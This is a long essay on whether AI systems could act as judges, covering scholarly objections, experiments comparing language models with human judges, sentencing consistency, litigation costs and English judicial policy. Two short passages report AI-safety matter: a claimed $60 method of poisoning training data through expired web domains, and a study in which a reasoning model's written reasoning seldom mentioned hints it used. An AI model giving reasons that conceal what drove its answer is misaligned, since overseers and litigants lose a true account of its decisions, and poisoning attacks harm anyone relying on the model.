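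Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz in Austria, set out a thorough version of the argument in 2026. Like Greco, she thinks the drafters of constitutions assumed human judges only because they knew no others, so a machine could hold the office if it had the abilities the office requires. Paar lists three: the social skills to establish the facts, the legal skills to assess them, and the ability to justify the result. She finds that machines fall short in all three. She also holds that they differ from judges in kind, not degree, so more data or computing power would not help.

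Paar is arguing against the American law professor Eugene Volokh, who proposed in 2019 that people should accept an AI judge once its written opinions persuade them as well as a human judge's do. She replies that a persuasive text is not enough, because a judgment also depends on how the judge reached it and whether the judge understands what they are doing. Paar relies on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who distinguished following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with it. A pocket calculator that compares our passenger's delay with the three-hour limit behaves in accordance with the rule without being aware that the rule exists.

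### Witnesses and the free assessment of evidence

Suppose the airline's station manager testifies that the storm halted flights at Munich airport, while another traveller says he watched planes land all evening. No legal rule determines which witness the judge must believe. Under section 286 of Germany's code of civil procedure, the court decides by its free conviction whether a factual claim is true, taking account of the whole hearing. Italian and Spanish judges have similar freedom with most kinds of evidence.

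Until the nineteenth century, many continental courts instead followed fixed rules of proof, under which two eyewitnesses or a confession could prove a serious crime. Such rules would be easy to program, but free assessment leaves very little to code. In 1970, in a case about a woman who claimed to be the Tsar's daughter Anastasia, the Federal Court of Justice said that the judge needs a degree of certainty that is enough for practical life and that silences doubts without removing them entirely. A statistical program might report an 83 per cent chance that the storm was severe, but somebody would still have to decide whether that is enough to silence doubt.

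Paar separates taking evidence from assessing it. To take evidence, a judge must hold a conversation in which each answer may change the next question. Paar accepts that AI systems seem structurally able to do this. She objects that they do not understand the answers, because they work with patterns in text, while a judge connects what a witness says with the judge's own experience of the world. Some of her evidence is out of date, such as OpenAI's warning on a help page that ChatGPT knew little about events after 2021. A court could test the practical part of her claim by asking experienced lawyers to compare a model's questions with a judge's.

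Witnesses also communicate through tone, posture and facial expression. Software can register expressions too brief for a judge to notice, as Paar points out. But to learn what those expressions mean, a system would need many recordings of witnesses who were known to be afraid, ashamed or lying, or known not to be, and courts rarely find that out for certain. For the same reason, it would be hard to show that the system reads witnesses better or worse than a judge. This is a sound objection to emotion-recognition software in court, which the AI Act classes as high-risk.

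Paar goes further and argues that only someone who has felt emotions can interpret them in a witness. She cites the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat. Nagel was writing about knowing how an experience feels. A machine may well lack that knowledge, but a judge mainly needs to know how frightened people tend to talk. German courts also rely less on demeanour than Paar's argument suggests. Since 1999 the Federal Court of Justice has required psychological experts on credibility to assume at first that a statement is untrue and then test that assumption. They do this largely by examining the statement's consistency and detail, which a language model can at least attempt.

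### Rules that need interpreting

*Subsumtionsautomat*, roughly "rule-applying machine", is an old insult among German lawyers for a judge who only matches facts to rules. In *Subsumtionsautomat 2.0*, Gless and Wohlers (2019) ask whether AI could now actually be such a machine. They quote the popular philosopher Richard David Precht, who told a newspaper that lawyers rarely need to think because law is one great system of order that a computer can work through quickly.

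Their answer uses the example of pre-trial detention, which is hard for a machine to decide even though courts rule on it so often that training data should be plentiful. The judge checks whether there is strong suspicion, which requires interpreting the offence just as the trial court will. The judge also needs a ground for detention, such as a risk of flight, which requires a forecast about one person. Finally, detention must be proportionate, which requires weighing everything about the case together.

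A judge also cannot tell which facts are relevant until she knows which rule applies, or which rule applies until she knows the facts. The legal theorist Karl Engisch described the judge's gaze as wandering back and forth between the facts and the rule. If the station manager mentions that the plane already had a broken valve that morning, the storm may no longer matter, and the judge has to ask whether a technical fault excuses the airline. Coded rules work badly when such unexpected facts emerge. A language model can take in the whole file and reconsider it when a new document arrives, so in this respect at least, the difference between machine and judge seems to be one of degree.

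Gless and Wohlers see a deeper difficulty in how lawyers interpret rules. Lawyers look at a rule's wording, its place in the statute, its history and its purpose, but they have no agreed ranking for when these point in different directions. To interpret a rule by its purpose, they must also evaluate what the rule is for. Gless and Wohlers doubt that anyone can turn this evaluation into an algorithm. But they wrote in 2019, and a language model does not need anyone to do so, because it has learned from many texts in which lawyers argue about purposes.

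Experiments can test how well a model interprets open-ended legal terms, and most of these experiments come from the United States. American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a statute, so its meaning depends partly on how the public understands the words. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested models in English and found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgments.

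Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, is more hopeful about machines applying the word "reasonable". He compared people and models in randomised trials across several legal settings, with more than 10,000 simulated judgments. Some models reproduced both people's answers and the pattern behind them. When judging negligence, for example, these models, like the human participants, gave more weight to social cues than to economic efficiency, although textbooks recommend the opposite.

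Both findings can be true, because a model may track the public's view when a researcher describes the situation carefully and still change its answer when someone words the question differently. A court would then have to worry about who writes the question. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the hope that judges could escape their own subjective choices by treating a model's output as empirical evidence of meaning. At a panel reported by Harvard Law School, one speaker described a way to tamper with a model's answers. The speaker said that, according to researchers at Google, someone can plant a false fact in the training data by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains.

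How ordinary speakers understand the words matters less in our passenger's case, because "extraordinary circumstances" is a term of EU law. The Court of Justice has defined it as events that are not inherent in the normal running of an airline and are beyond its actual control. A survey of the public would not settle whether a July thunderstorm qualifies. The judge has to work from that definition, earlier rulings and the purpose of protecting passengers, so a good European test would look quite different from the American ones.

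Interpreting the law does not settle every question. When a newspaper reports on a politician's illness, press freedom and privacy both count, and the law may allow more than one answer. Paar thinks machines fail most clearly in such cases. The judge responsible for the case must reflect and make the choice herself. A trained system treats differences between past judges as noise to filter out. If it copies their most common answer, it relies on their discretion and does not exercise its own.

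Gless and Wohlers observe that real courts often sentence minor traffic and drug offences schematically, using a handful of factors. By Paar's standard, a judge who applies the local tariff for driving without a licence would not be exercising discretion either. Her account of the ideal judge is attractive, but her argument suits the privacy case much better than most of the routine work of criminal courts.

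### Whether training on old judgments freezes the law

Our passenger has a claim only because the EU's Court of Justice departed from what earlier courts had decided. The text of the 2004 regulation grants compensation for cancelled flights, but meals and other assistance for late ones. When the Sturgeon family arrived in Frankfurt about 25 hours late, German courts rejected their claim because the flight was delayed, not cancelled. In November 2009 the Court of Justice held in *Sturgeon* that passengers who arrive at least three hours late are entitled to the same compensation. As with the diesel buyers, a program trained on the earlier judgments would probably have predicted that the family would lose.

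According to Gless and Wohlers, a human judge can notice that a correctly applied rule produces the wrong result. She may then narrow the rule or read it in the light of the constitution, perhaps because society has changed in ways that the case file does not mention. A program that follows a fixed decision tree cannot detect when this is needed. If engineers connected it to more information, they would still have to choose which social developments to include, and the program would still lack the ethical judgment to conclude that the old result was wrong.

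The objection is decisive against systems that only predict. It is less clearly decisive against language models, because their training texts include dissenting opinions, academic criticism and arguments for changing the law. A current model will argue competently, if asked, that delayed passengers deserve the same treatment as those whose flights were cancelled. It is harder to say whether a model would reach that conclusion on its own when precedent pointed the other way. A further danger is that, if machines ever write most judgments, later systems will learn largely from the output of earlier ones.

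The legislature or a higher court could correct the machine, and lower courts mostly follow precedent anyway. But higher courts depend on lower-court judges to try new arguments and refer awkward questions to the EU Court of Justice. A country that replaced all its lower-court judges with machines would have fewer places where a change in the law could begin.

### Language models and judges on the same cases

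Researchers were predicting court outcomes long before language models. In 2016 a team led by Nikolaos Aletras reported 79 per cent accuracy in predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, although its program used the Court's own summary of the facts, taken from the judgment itself. Gless and Wohlers mention a 2017 program by Daniel Katz and colleagues that predicted over 70 per cent of the US Supreme Court's decisions. These systems predicted who would win but did not analyse the case or write a judgment, so they provide little evidence about whether a machine can judge.

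The newer experiments give a model the same materials that judges received. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to repeat an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal by a war criminal before an international tribunal. The experiment varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, which produced four versions of the case. Each judge saw only one version, so differences between the groups show what influenced them.

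In Spamann and Klöhn's results, published in 2016, the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rate at which they upheld the conviction differed by about 45 percentage points between the two defendants, whose personal characteristics were legally irrelevant. GPT-4o was strongly affected by the precedent but not by sympathy for the defendant, much like law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried different prompts, but none made it behave more like the judges. They call GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one who follows legal rules and ignores everything else.

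Their successor paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary dispute, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and injures him in an accident. The participants had to decide which state's law governed the claim. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule might select the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard selects the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case reached it only about half the time, and somewhat more often under the rule, though that difference was not statistically significant.

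The result is impressive, but the score depends on what counts as correct. The correct answer is easy to identify under the rule, but under the standard a judge who finds a closer connection with the other state may be making a defensible choice that the researchers would still record as an error. The choice of applicable law is also a technical question, on which a court wants the rule to be followed. The result therefore does not show that GPT-5 is twice as good as a federal judge at deciding a custody dispute.

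Sentencing leaves more room for discretion. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models with judges, using the judges' average sentence as the benchmark while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The paper suggests that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges and are "closer to any plausible ground truth".

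The last claim does not follow. Suppose five judges give the same offender two, three, four, five and six years. Their sentences differ from the mean of four years by an average of 1.2 years, while a model that proposes three and a half years differs from it by only half a year. But if the right sentence is six years, the judges are off by two years on average and the model by two and a half. The study does show that models have learned roughly how judges sentence and vary less in doing so. That would matter to a defendant who worries about drawing a harsh judge, but it does not show that the sentences are right, because a court can be consistent and still too lenient.

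In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) conclude that human judgment has an element that AI by its nature cannot replicate, and that courts should use AI to support judges rather than replace them. The first claim goes beyond their data, since an experiment with one model and one case cannot show what AI is unable to do by nature. The AI model Claude drafted the post, and Posner and Saran edited it lightly. In a later lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner predicted more modestly that language models are unlikely to replace judges anytime soon.

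It is also unclear which side the war crimes experiment supports. A Washington Post column, reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the result shows either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. The experiment cannot settle which, because its designers chose a characteristic that the law treats as irrelevant, and by that standard the judges made a mistake. But in other cases a judge's sympathy for a litigant may be the first sign that a rule is affecting people it was never meant for, and a system that never responds to that sympathy would be slow to detect the problem. GPT-4o's formalism therefore gives some support to the fear that machines would stop the law from developing.

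The two car and war crimes experiments gave participants the facts on paper. Nobody questioned a witness, noticed a missing document or decided whom to believe, so the results don't measure the first of Paar's three abilities. This limit matters more for this debate than the experiments' small size.

### Reasons written after the outcome

Section 286 also requires the German judge to state in the judgment the reasons that convinced her. Paar distinguishes producing a judgment, which means deciding the case, from presenting it, which means giving reasons, but she insists that the two belong together. A judge may not order a result that she cannot justify in law, so the duty to give reasons limits what she can decide. If a judge decides on other grounds and looks for legal arguments afterwards, Paar calls the reasons a pretence.

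Engineers have several ways to explain a trained system's output. They can show which features of the case influenced it most, or how the result would change if, for example, a delay had been an hour shorter. They can also build a simpler model that imitates the original. In Paar's view, all of these methods let an outsider look into the machine, much like reading the court's file, whereas a judge has to explain her decision herself. Gless and Wohlers argue that a program could document how it reached a result, but that with machine learning, following that record would often take enormous effort. They also reject dropping the duty to give reasons in mass proceedings, because nobody could then detect and correct mistakes.

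A language model can produce both a decision and the reasons for it. It builds its text piece by piece, so if a court asks for the outcome first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced it. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the outcome, and developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer. Even then, the reasons may leave out something that affected the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

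Human judges do something very similar. In the experiment by Spamann and Klöhn, the defendant's personal characteristics strongly affected the outcome, yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy without mentioning them. Gless and Wohlers refer to what German lawyers call apocryphal grounds for detention. For example, a judge may detain a suspect partly to encourage a confession, and then write that the suspect might flee. If reasons count only when they state what actually led to the decision, many human judgments would fail that test too.

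Having to write reasons may still change a human judge's decision in a way that it does not change a machine's. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they have settled on a result but cannot find an honest argument for it, and so change their minds. A court could imitate this by having one system draft the reasons and another reject any outcome that they do not support. Whether this would work as well would have to be tested. Much of the value of reasons to the losing party and the appeal court is that they have a text to attack, and they can attack a machine's text just as they would a judge's.

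### The right result for the wrong reason

Ebrahimi Afrouzi bases his objection to even a perfectly accurate machine on a thought experiment. He starts with Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human behaviour from the movement of particles. If such a Martian became a judge, it could predict every word a human judge would have written. Ebrahimi Afrouzi then imagines a "syntax monster", which makes equally perfect predictions from statistical patterns in earlier texts.

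Both creatures rule that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, as a human judge would. Tom asks why. The Martian can only say that certain particles were in certain places, and the monster can only say that certain patterns of characters tend to follow others. Tom wanted to know what justifies the order, but they have told him what caused it or what it correlates with. A human judge might give a bad reason, but would at least be trying to justify the order. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that any desirable legal system requires both a correct result and a correct rationale, and that systems which reason by correlation cannot supply the rationale.

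He contrasts this with economics, where nothing would be missing if the monster replaced an economist who forecasts the market, because the economist's own report rests on causes and correlations. Adjudication is different because even an accurate forecast of the right judgment is not itself a judgment.

This explains well what is wrong with a program that tells our passenger she lost because claims mentioning July thunderstorms usually fail. But Ebrahimi Afrouzi's claim is about correlative systems, so it may not apply to a simple decision tree, because the steps the tree can list are the legal grounds for the order.

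Language models are the difficult case because a model asked to explain its decision will cite the regulation and argue about the storm. Ebrahimi Afrouzi can reply that it is still predicting text. But a human judge's brain also works by physical causes, as the Martian example shows, and we do not conclude that she has no reasons. To distinguish the model from the judge, he needs to show that the arguments it writes play no real part in what it decides. The existence of a statistical description of the machine is not enough to show this. The Anthropic experiment suggests that the arguments sometimes play no real part, but his claim about machines "by their very nature" requires that they never do.

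### Which objections would survive a better system

Some, but not all, of the objections would disappear if a future system questioned witnesses as skilfully as an experienced judge, gave the same answer however a question was phrased, and wrote judgments that appeal courts rarely overturned.

| Objection | Could better performance answer it? |
|---|---|
| The machine asks witnesses poor questions or misreads a file | Yes |
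| Its interpretation changes with the wording of the question | Yes |
| It cannot tell whether a witness is lying | Only in part, since courts rarely learn the truth with which to test it |
| It repeats old law | Largely, if it can recognise when to depart from precedent and courts want it to |
| Its reasons do not show what produced the outcome | Perhaps, if engineers find a way to verify the connection |
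| It predicts a judgment and has no normative rationale | No, according to Ebrahimi Afrouzi |
| It acts in accordance with rules without understanding them | No, according to Paar |
| It cannot make a value judgment of its own | No, according to Paar |

Paar presents nearly all of her objections as differences in kind, but many of them belong in the upper part of the table. Her claims that a system struggles with an expert's report or misses an industry custom are about its performance, and need to be checked again every year. Her argument is strongest where it depends on what a judgment is, because no benchmark can refute that.

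The most basic objections all assume that what makes a text a judgment is how somebody reached it. People who see courts mainly as a service for settling disputes correctly have little reason to accept this. If the passenger receives the right sum and sound reasons, she may not mind that the program understood neither. A man convicted of murder could reasonably demand more, because a conviction also assigns blame, and it is hard to see how a program that does not understand rules could blame anyone for breaking them.

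Gless and Wohlers reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They call the machine's decision an *aliud*, a legal term for something different in kind from what was ordered, and say that the choice between a machine's decision and a human judge's depends on what a society wants its courts to do. Whichever it chooses, they consider the right to have a human judge review the machine's decision indispensable. Such a review would also answer much of Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection, since Tom could then ask a person why he has to pay. It would not help him if he didn't know he could appeal, or decided that ten shillings were not worth the trouble.

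## The case for letting a machine decide some cases

Gless and Wohlers would accept a machine's decision only if a human judge can review it. Many of those who want machines to decide some cases agree, and they mainly argue that machines should be compared with the courts as they are now. Human judges answer the same question differently, often after a long wait, and suing costs so much that many people with a good claim never start. A passenger who gives up €250 because a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble has also suffered a wrong outcome, and no human judge ever looks at it. The right to a human judge is of no use to her if she can't afford to sue, and she would be better off with a program that could decide her claim in minutes, at almost no cost and about as accurately as a judge.

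### Like cases, different judges

The best evidence of inconsistency between judges comes from courts that assign cases at random, because each judge then gets roughly the same mix of cases. Norwegian courts assign many criminal cases this way. Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues (2020) used this practice to study how prison affects offenders, and their method worked only because some judges sent more defendants to prison than others.

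Volker Grundies of the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg compared sentences across German court districts, adjusting for the offence and the offender's record. Courts in Upper Bavaria and around Frankfurt were harsher than average, while courts in Baden were milder. Nink points out in *The fully automated court decision is an illusion* that German law does not recognise a regional sentencing tradition as a reason to treat offenders differently.

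Judges can also be influenced by numbers that have nothing to do with the case. In an experiment by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006), German lawyers, most of them early in their careers, read about a shoplifter and rolled dice to set the sentence the prosecutor demanded. The dice were loaded to give either three or nine months. Participants gave an average sentence of 5.3 months when the demand was three months and 7.8 when it was nine, although they knew the demand came from dice.

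The most famous study in this field, which people often cite as proof that hungry judges are harsh, is much less reliable. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session. That share fell almost to zero before the next meal break, then returned to about 65 per cent after it.

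Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in the same year that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. In 2016 the psychologist Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases in a session will mostly be refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce much of the drop even if hunger had no effect. The study therefore doesn't establish how much hunger matters, but the argument that human judges are inconsistent does not depend on it.

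This evidence supports helping judges at least as well as it supports replacing them. Nink takes it very seriously but rules out full automation on both technical and constitutional grounds. He would have software propose a sentence based on comparable cases and examples that experts have assessed, and leave the judge free to reject it. He also warns that a machine with a discriminatory tendency will discriminate consistently. If a harsh program handled every case, no defendant could avoid it by being assigned a more lenient judge.

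### Delay, cost and the expected flood of claims

CEPEJ estimates how many days courts would need to clear their pending cases by dividing the number pending at the end of a year by the number resolved during it, then multiplying by 365. In its 2024 evaluation, which used 2022 figures, the European median for civil and commercial disputes at first instance was about 240 days, and the Italian figure was about 540. An individual lawsuit can take much more or less time.

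The cost can be a bigger obstacle than the wait. Under the fee tables Germany has used since June 2025, a court charges €120 to decide a claim of up to €500. If both sides hire lawyers, their statutory fees add roughly €350, and the loser normally pays everything. The passenger would risk about €470 to recover €250. Companies will pursue the claim at no risk to her, but they keep a good part of the money if they win.

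In England, Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, came to a similar conclusion in a 2016 official review. He found that the main weakness of civil justice was that people could not afford to pursue small and medium claims, because of lawyers' fees and the risk of having to pay the other side's. Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, argues that AI is about to remove much of this barrier, because a chatbot can turn an angry account of a grievance into a passable statement of claim almost for free. He therefore expects a "tsunami" of small claims from people without lawyers, which the courts cannot handle with their present staff. Civil courts used to make an annual surplus of about £100 million, but it disappeared in the pandemic. Briggs doubts that taxpayers will fund many more civil judges while criminal courts have such a backlog.

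The latest budget fits that expectation. Storey reports in *David Lammy considering bringing AI to the courts* that funding for courts and tribunals in England and Wales rose from £2.538 billion to £2.785 billion for 2026/27, and that the Ministry of Justice said this would let it lift the limit on sitting days in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime.

The best objection is that courts can get much of the saving without a robot judge. Stuttgart cleared most of its diesel appeals while judges still signed every decision, though the software was not the only cause. A free machine court might also attract more claims, good and bad, because losing would cost nothing. But if the surge in claims Briggs expects arrives, the time judges need to read and approve each decision will limit how fast courts can work, however quickly the software drafts.

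### Pastor's laws without interpretation

Daniel Pastor, the Argentine jurist who attributes resistance to robot judges to laziness, wants to change the laws as well as the judges. According to Florio's *Le declinazioni della Giustizia*, Pastor thinks criminal justice has hardly changed since 399 BC, when an Athenian jury sentenced Socrates to death by a larger majority than had found him guilty. Some jurors must therefore have voted for his death even though they thought him innocent. Pastor thinks courts have remained discretionary and capricious ever since, despite the rights and guarantees that lawyers have added.

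Lawyers often object that machines cannot interpret statutes. Pastor, writing in 2022, accepts this and proposes to give up interpretation. He believes two centuries of experience show that any text can mean anything if someone has the power to impose a reading of it. He therefore wants legislatures to write laws "with algorithmic reasoning", so that a machine can apply them to the facts established at trial without interpreting them. He thinks Enlightenment writers were right to want an automatic judge, and that later generations dropped the idea only because nobody could build one.

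For our passenger, this might mean replacing "extraordinary circumstances" with a list of measurements, such as gusts above 45 knots at the airport in the hour before departure. Before suing, she could look up the wind speed and know whether she had a claim. The three-hour threshold already works like this, and it gives both sides a certainty that the storm defence does not.

Legislatures have tried to write such laws before. The Prussian General Code of 1794 had more than 19,000 provisions, and judges who were unsure what one meant had to ask a state commission instead of interpreting it themselves. Prussia dropped this requirement within a few years. In 2021, the British government introduced a compensation tariff for whiplash, a neck injury common in car accidents. A victim who recovered within three months would get £240, and the sum rose the longer the injury lasted. But many victims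 also hurt a knee or a shoulder, and the law did not make clear how to combine the tariff with ordinary damages for the other injury. The Supreme Court answered that question in *Hassam v Rabot* (2024).

The wind-speed rule would also produce some bad results. Unless the legislature anticipated both cases, an airline would have to pay when lightning closed the airport on a calm evening, but not when its plane had a broken valve on a windy day. Someone would still have to find the facts. Pastor writes about criminal law, where the difficult question is often whether to believe a witness, and a clearer statute does not help answer that question.

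Language models have since weakened his starting point, because they can produce an interpretation of a vague term. This should not reassure him, since a model that chooses among possible readings does what he wants judges to stop doing. His proposal requires coded rules. It is unrealistic for criminal justice, but tariffs and fixed sums show that it works for some questions in some fields. Those fields are the natural place to try a robot judge.

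### Huq and the well-calibrated machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks whether people have a general right to have a human rather than a machine make the state's decisions about them, for example on bail or welfare. He considers four possible justifications and finds that none supports a general right.

Huq considers four justifications for a general right to a human decision. The first is accuracy, but a machine can be more accurate than the officials it replaces. The second is people's interest in taking part in the decision and receiving reasons. Many human decisions give people little chance to take part and little explanation, and a state could build a hearing into a process in which a machine decides. The third is the objection that a machine treats people as members of a group without considering them individually,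 but human officials also rely on generalisations, often without noticing. The last is harm to people outside the case, which Huq does not think calls for a general right either.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a program is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, of every 100 people it gives a 30 per cent risk of missing their trial, about 30 miss it. Huq uses the idea more broadly, as a way to deal with unfair procedure, invasions of privacy and discrimination. On this view, if a bad program keeps a defendant in jail, he should demand a better program, which may help him more than an overworked official with the same bad information would.

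His argument is much stronger for predictions than for judgments. A state can find out later whether a released defendant came to his trial. No later event shows whether the storm was extreme enough to excuse the airline, so a court could only compare the program's decisions with those of human judges, whose inconsistency was the reason for wanting the program.

Enforcing the right raises a further difficulty, because a person who thinks the program is badly calibrated has to complain to somebody, and she may also doubt any program that hears the complaint. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was then Master of the Rolls, makes a related point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026). He accepts that a government may use AI to set the amount of someone's pension, but a final court decision is that person's last chance to challenge the amount. So Huq may be correct that people have no general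 right to a human decision, but they could still have a right to one at the last stage.

### Which cases, and on what terms

Those discussed here who take the idea seriously do not want to start with murder trials. Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested low-value civil disputes as one possible area for experiments and said that serious criminal cases were "plainly a very different matter", according to Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that Lord Briggs also distinguishes low-value online consumer claims, which may suit AI, from other disputes.

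Supporters often mention eBay. Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, says the company deals with 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, 90 per cent of them without human involvement. The figures show that people will use a fast automated procedure. They are weaker evidence about courts, because eBay's system tries to get buyer and seller to agree, and a dissatisfied buyer can still sue.

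A low value doesn't make a case easy. An airline passenger's €250 claim may depend on whether a storm was extreme, while a bank's €250,000 claim may rest on a contract that nobody disputes. It would make more sense to select cases by what the parties disagree about, and cap the amount to limit the harm from mistakes.

Awards that can be calculated are another candidate for machine decisions. Vos expects automation to begin with matters such as personal injury damages and share valuation. In his April lecture he cites Le Club des Juristes, a French think tank that recommends considering algorithmic systems for injury compensation, and he says assessing these damages is largely mechanical once a machine has all the relevant rulings.

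France's own experience suggests that this is harder than it sounds. In March 2020 a decree allowed the justice ministry to develop DataJust, an algorithm that would learn from court decisions how much compensation victims received for each kind of injury. It was meant to give judges and victims reference values, not to decide cases. The ministry abandoned it in January 2022. Lost wages can be calculated, but judges can't look up an amount for pain unless someone has already set one, as Britain did for whiplash.

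Automation could be easier to justify when the parties agree to it. According to Hilborne, Sales pointed out that the case law on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights already allows people to waive their rights if they do so knowingly and voluntarily. The argument is simplest for commercial parties, who are used to arbitration. The American Arbitration Association has announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, up to a limit of $25,000 or $50,000 (Vos found it unclear which). A human arbitrator still reviews each draft award, so the AI does not decide cases alone.

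For consumers, agreement can mean very little. In the Netherlands, health insurers named a private arbitration body, e-Court, in their standard terms. Customers who owed premiums had a month to choose a state court instead, and software did most of the work of producing e-Court's rulings. E-Court needed permission from the state courts to have its rulings enforced. Debt advisers published a critical report in January 2018, and the courts soon stopped giving that permission routinely.

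The European Court of Human Rights also considers whether a person chose freely. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), it held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted arbitration, because refusing would have meant giving up her profession. A passenger who can have a machine's decision today or a human's in eighteen months is under less pressure than Pechstein was, but a state can make almost anyone consent if it lets its courts become slow enough. Vos predicts that acceptance will "rapidly become automatic" once people see how much cheaper and faster the machine is. He presents this as a reason to expect change, but it is also a reason to doubt consent as a safeguard. Greco's objection that fear can extort consent would also apply to impatience.

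The remaining scheme lets a machine decide first and gives the losing party human review on request. Sales proposes using AI as a specialist first-instance decision-maker, supervised by a human court, in fields such as planning, regulation and welfare. He relies on European Court of Human Rights rulings about administrative decisions. In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), for example, the Court accepted a planning inspector's decision even though the High Court's review was largely limited to errors of law. But the Court gave weight to the inspector's fair procedure, so the ruling does not show that a machine could have taken his place.

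Much depends on what the human judge does when the losing party asks for a review. If the judge only checks for legal errors, the program's finding about the storm will usually stand. A judge who hears the case afresh gives the loser a much better chance to contest that finding. Welfare is also an odd place to start using these programs, because people who are ill or poor may lose more from a wrong decision than our passenger would, and may find it harder to challenge.

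### Ten thousand flight claims

Suppose a court gives 10,000 flight claims to a program, and every loser may have a human judge decide the case again for free. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the program gets 5 per cent of the cases wrong and 20 per cent of losers object. To begin with, assume that losers who should have won object no more often than losers who deserved to lose.

The program makes 500 wrong decisions. In 100 of these, the loser objects and a human judge hears the case. In the other 400, the loser does not object and the wrong decision stands. The judges hear 2,000 cases instead of 10,000. In general, the number of wrong decisions that never reach a human judge is the number of claims, times the error rate, times the share of wrongly decided losers who do not object.

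| Program's error rate | 10% of losers object | 20% object | 50% object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (200 wrong decisions) | 180 never reach a human | 160 | 100 |
| 5% (500 wrong decisions) | 450 | 400 | 250 |
| 10% (1,000 wrong decisions) | 900 | 800 | 500 |

The result is worse if the judges also get 5 per cent of their cases wrong. They correct 95 of the 100 wrong decisions that reach them but also overturn 95 of the 1,900 right ones. The court has paid for 2,000 hearings and still has 500 wrong decisions, as many as before.

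A right to a human therefore reduces errors only if the human is more accurate than the machine or if people who wrongly lost are more likely to ask for one. They probably are, to some extent, because someone who has the weather report has more reason to object. If 40 per cent of those who wrongly lost object and 15 per cent of the other losers do, the judges hear 1,625 cases, correct 190 errors and make about 71 new ones, which leaves 381 wrong decisions. Judges who decided all 10,000 claims with the same error rate would leave 500 and hear about six times as many cases. But with a right to a human, 300 people or companies still lose wrongly without any human having looked at their case.

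The average also doesn't show who those losers are. Suppose half of the original 500 errors harm passengers and half harm airlines. An airline with a legal department might object in 90 per cent of the cases it loses, and passengers in only 10 per cent. Then 250 errors never reach a human, and passengers suffer 225 of them. The program makes the same number of mistakes against each side, but the overall system favours airlines because they use the right to object more often.

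A court could have judges check a random 500 of the 8,000 unchallenged decisions in the first example, where they should find about 25 errors. This would let the court estimate the true error rate, which it can't do from objections alone. Software's mistakes are also usually easier to trace than human judges' mistakes, because they tend to come in groups. For instance, a program might misread the arrival times from one airport. When one passenger wins her objection for that reason, the court could reopen every case with the same fault, including those of people who never complained.

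### How senior English judges divide

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its courts, but the European Convention on Human Rights does. Its senior judges have disagreed in public about how far automation should go. In April 2026 Vos said that economics would inevitably lead machines to inform or direct routine judicial decisions. In August he put more stress on the limits. He says the rule of law requires that nobody face a machine's judgment without fully informed consent, and he doubts that an AI could ever be an "independent and impartial tribunal" under Article 6 of the Convention. He also says Parliament would have to change the law first. Still, he thinks people will probably come to accept machines for small disputes at first instance because they are cheaper.

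On 9 October Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued a policy for the judiciary of England and Wales. He was due to succeed Vos as Master of the Rolls in November. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Legal Cheek quotes a stricter sentence, which says that AI tools "must not determine the outcome of a case". According to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, a judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. The courts have piloted AI for tasks such as transcription, chronologies and summaries. Birss himself used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023 and called it "jolly useful", though he already knew the answer he wanted.

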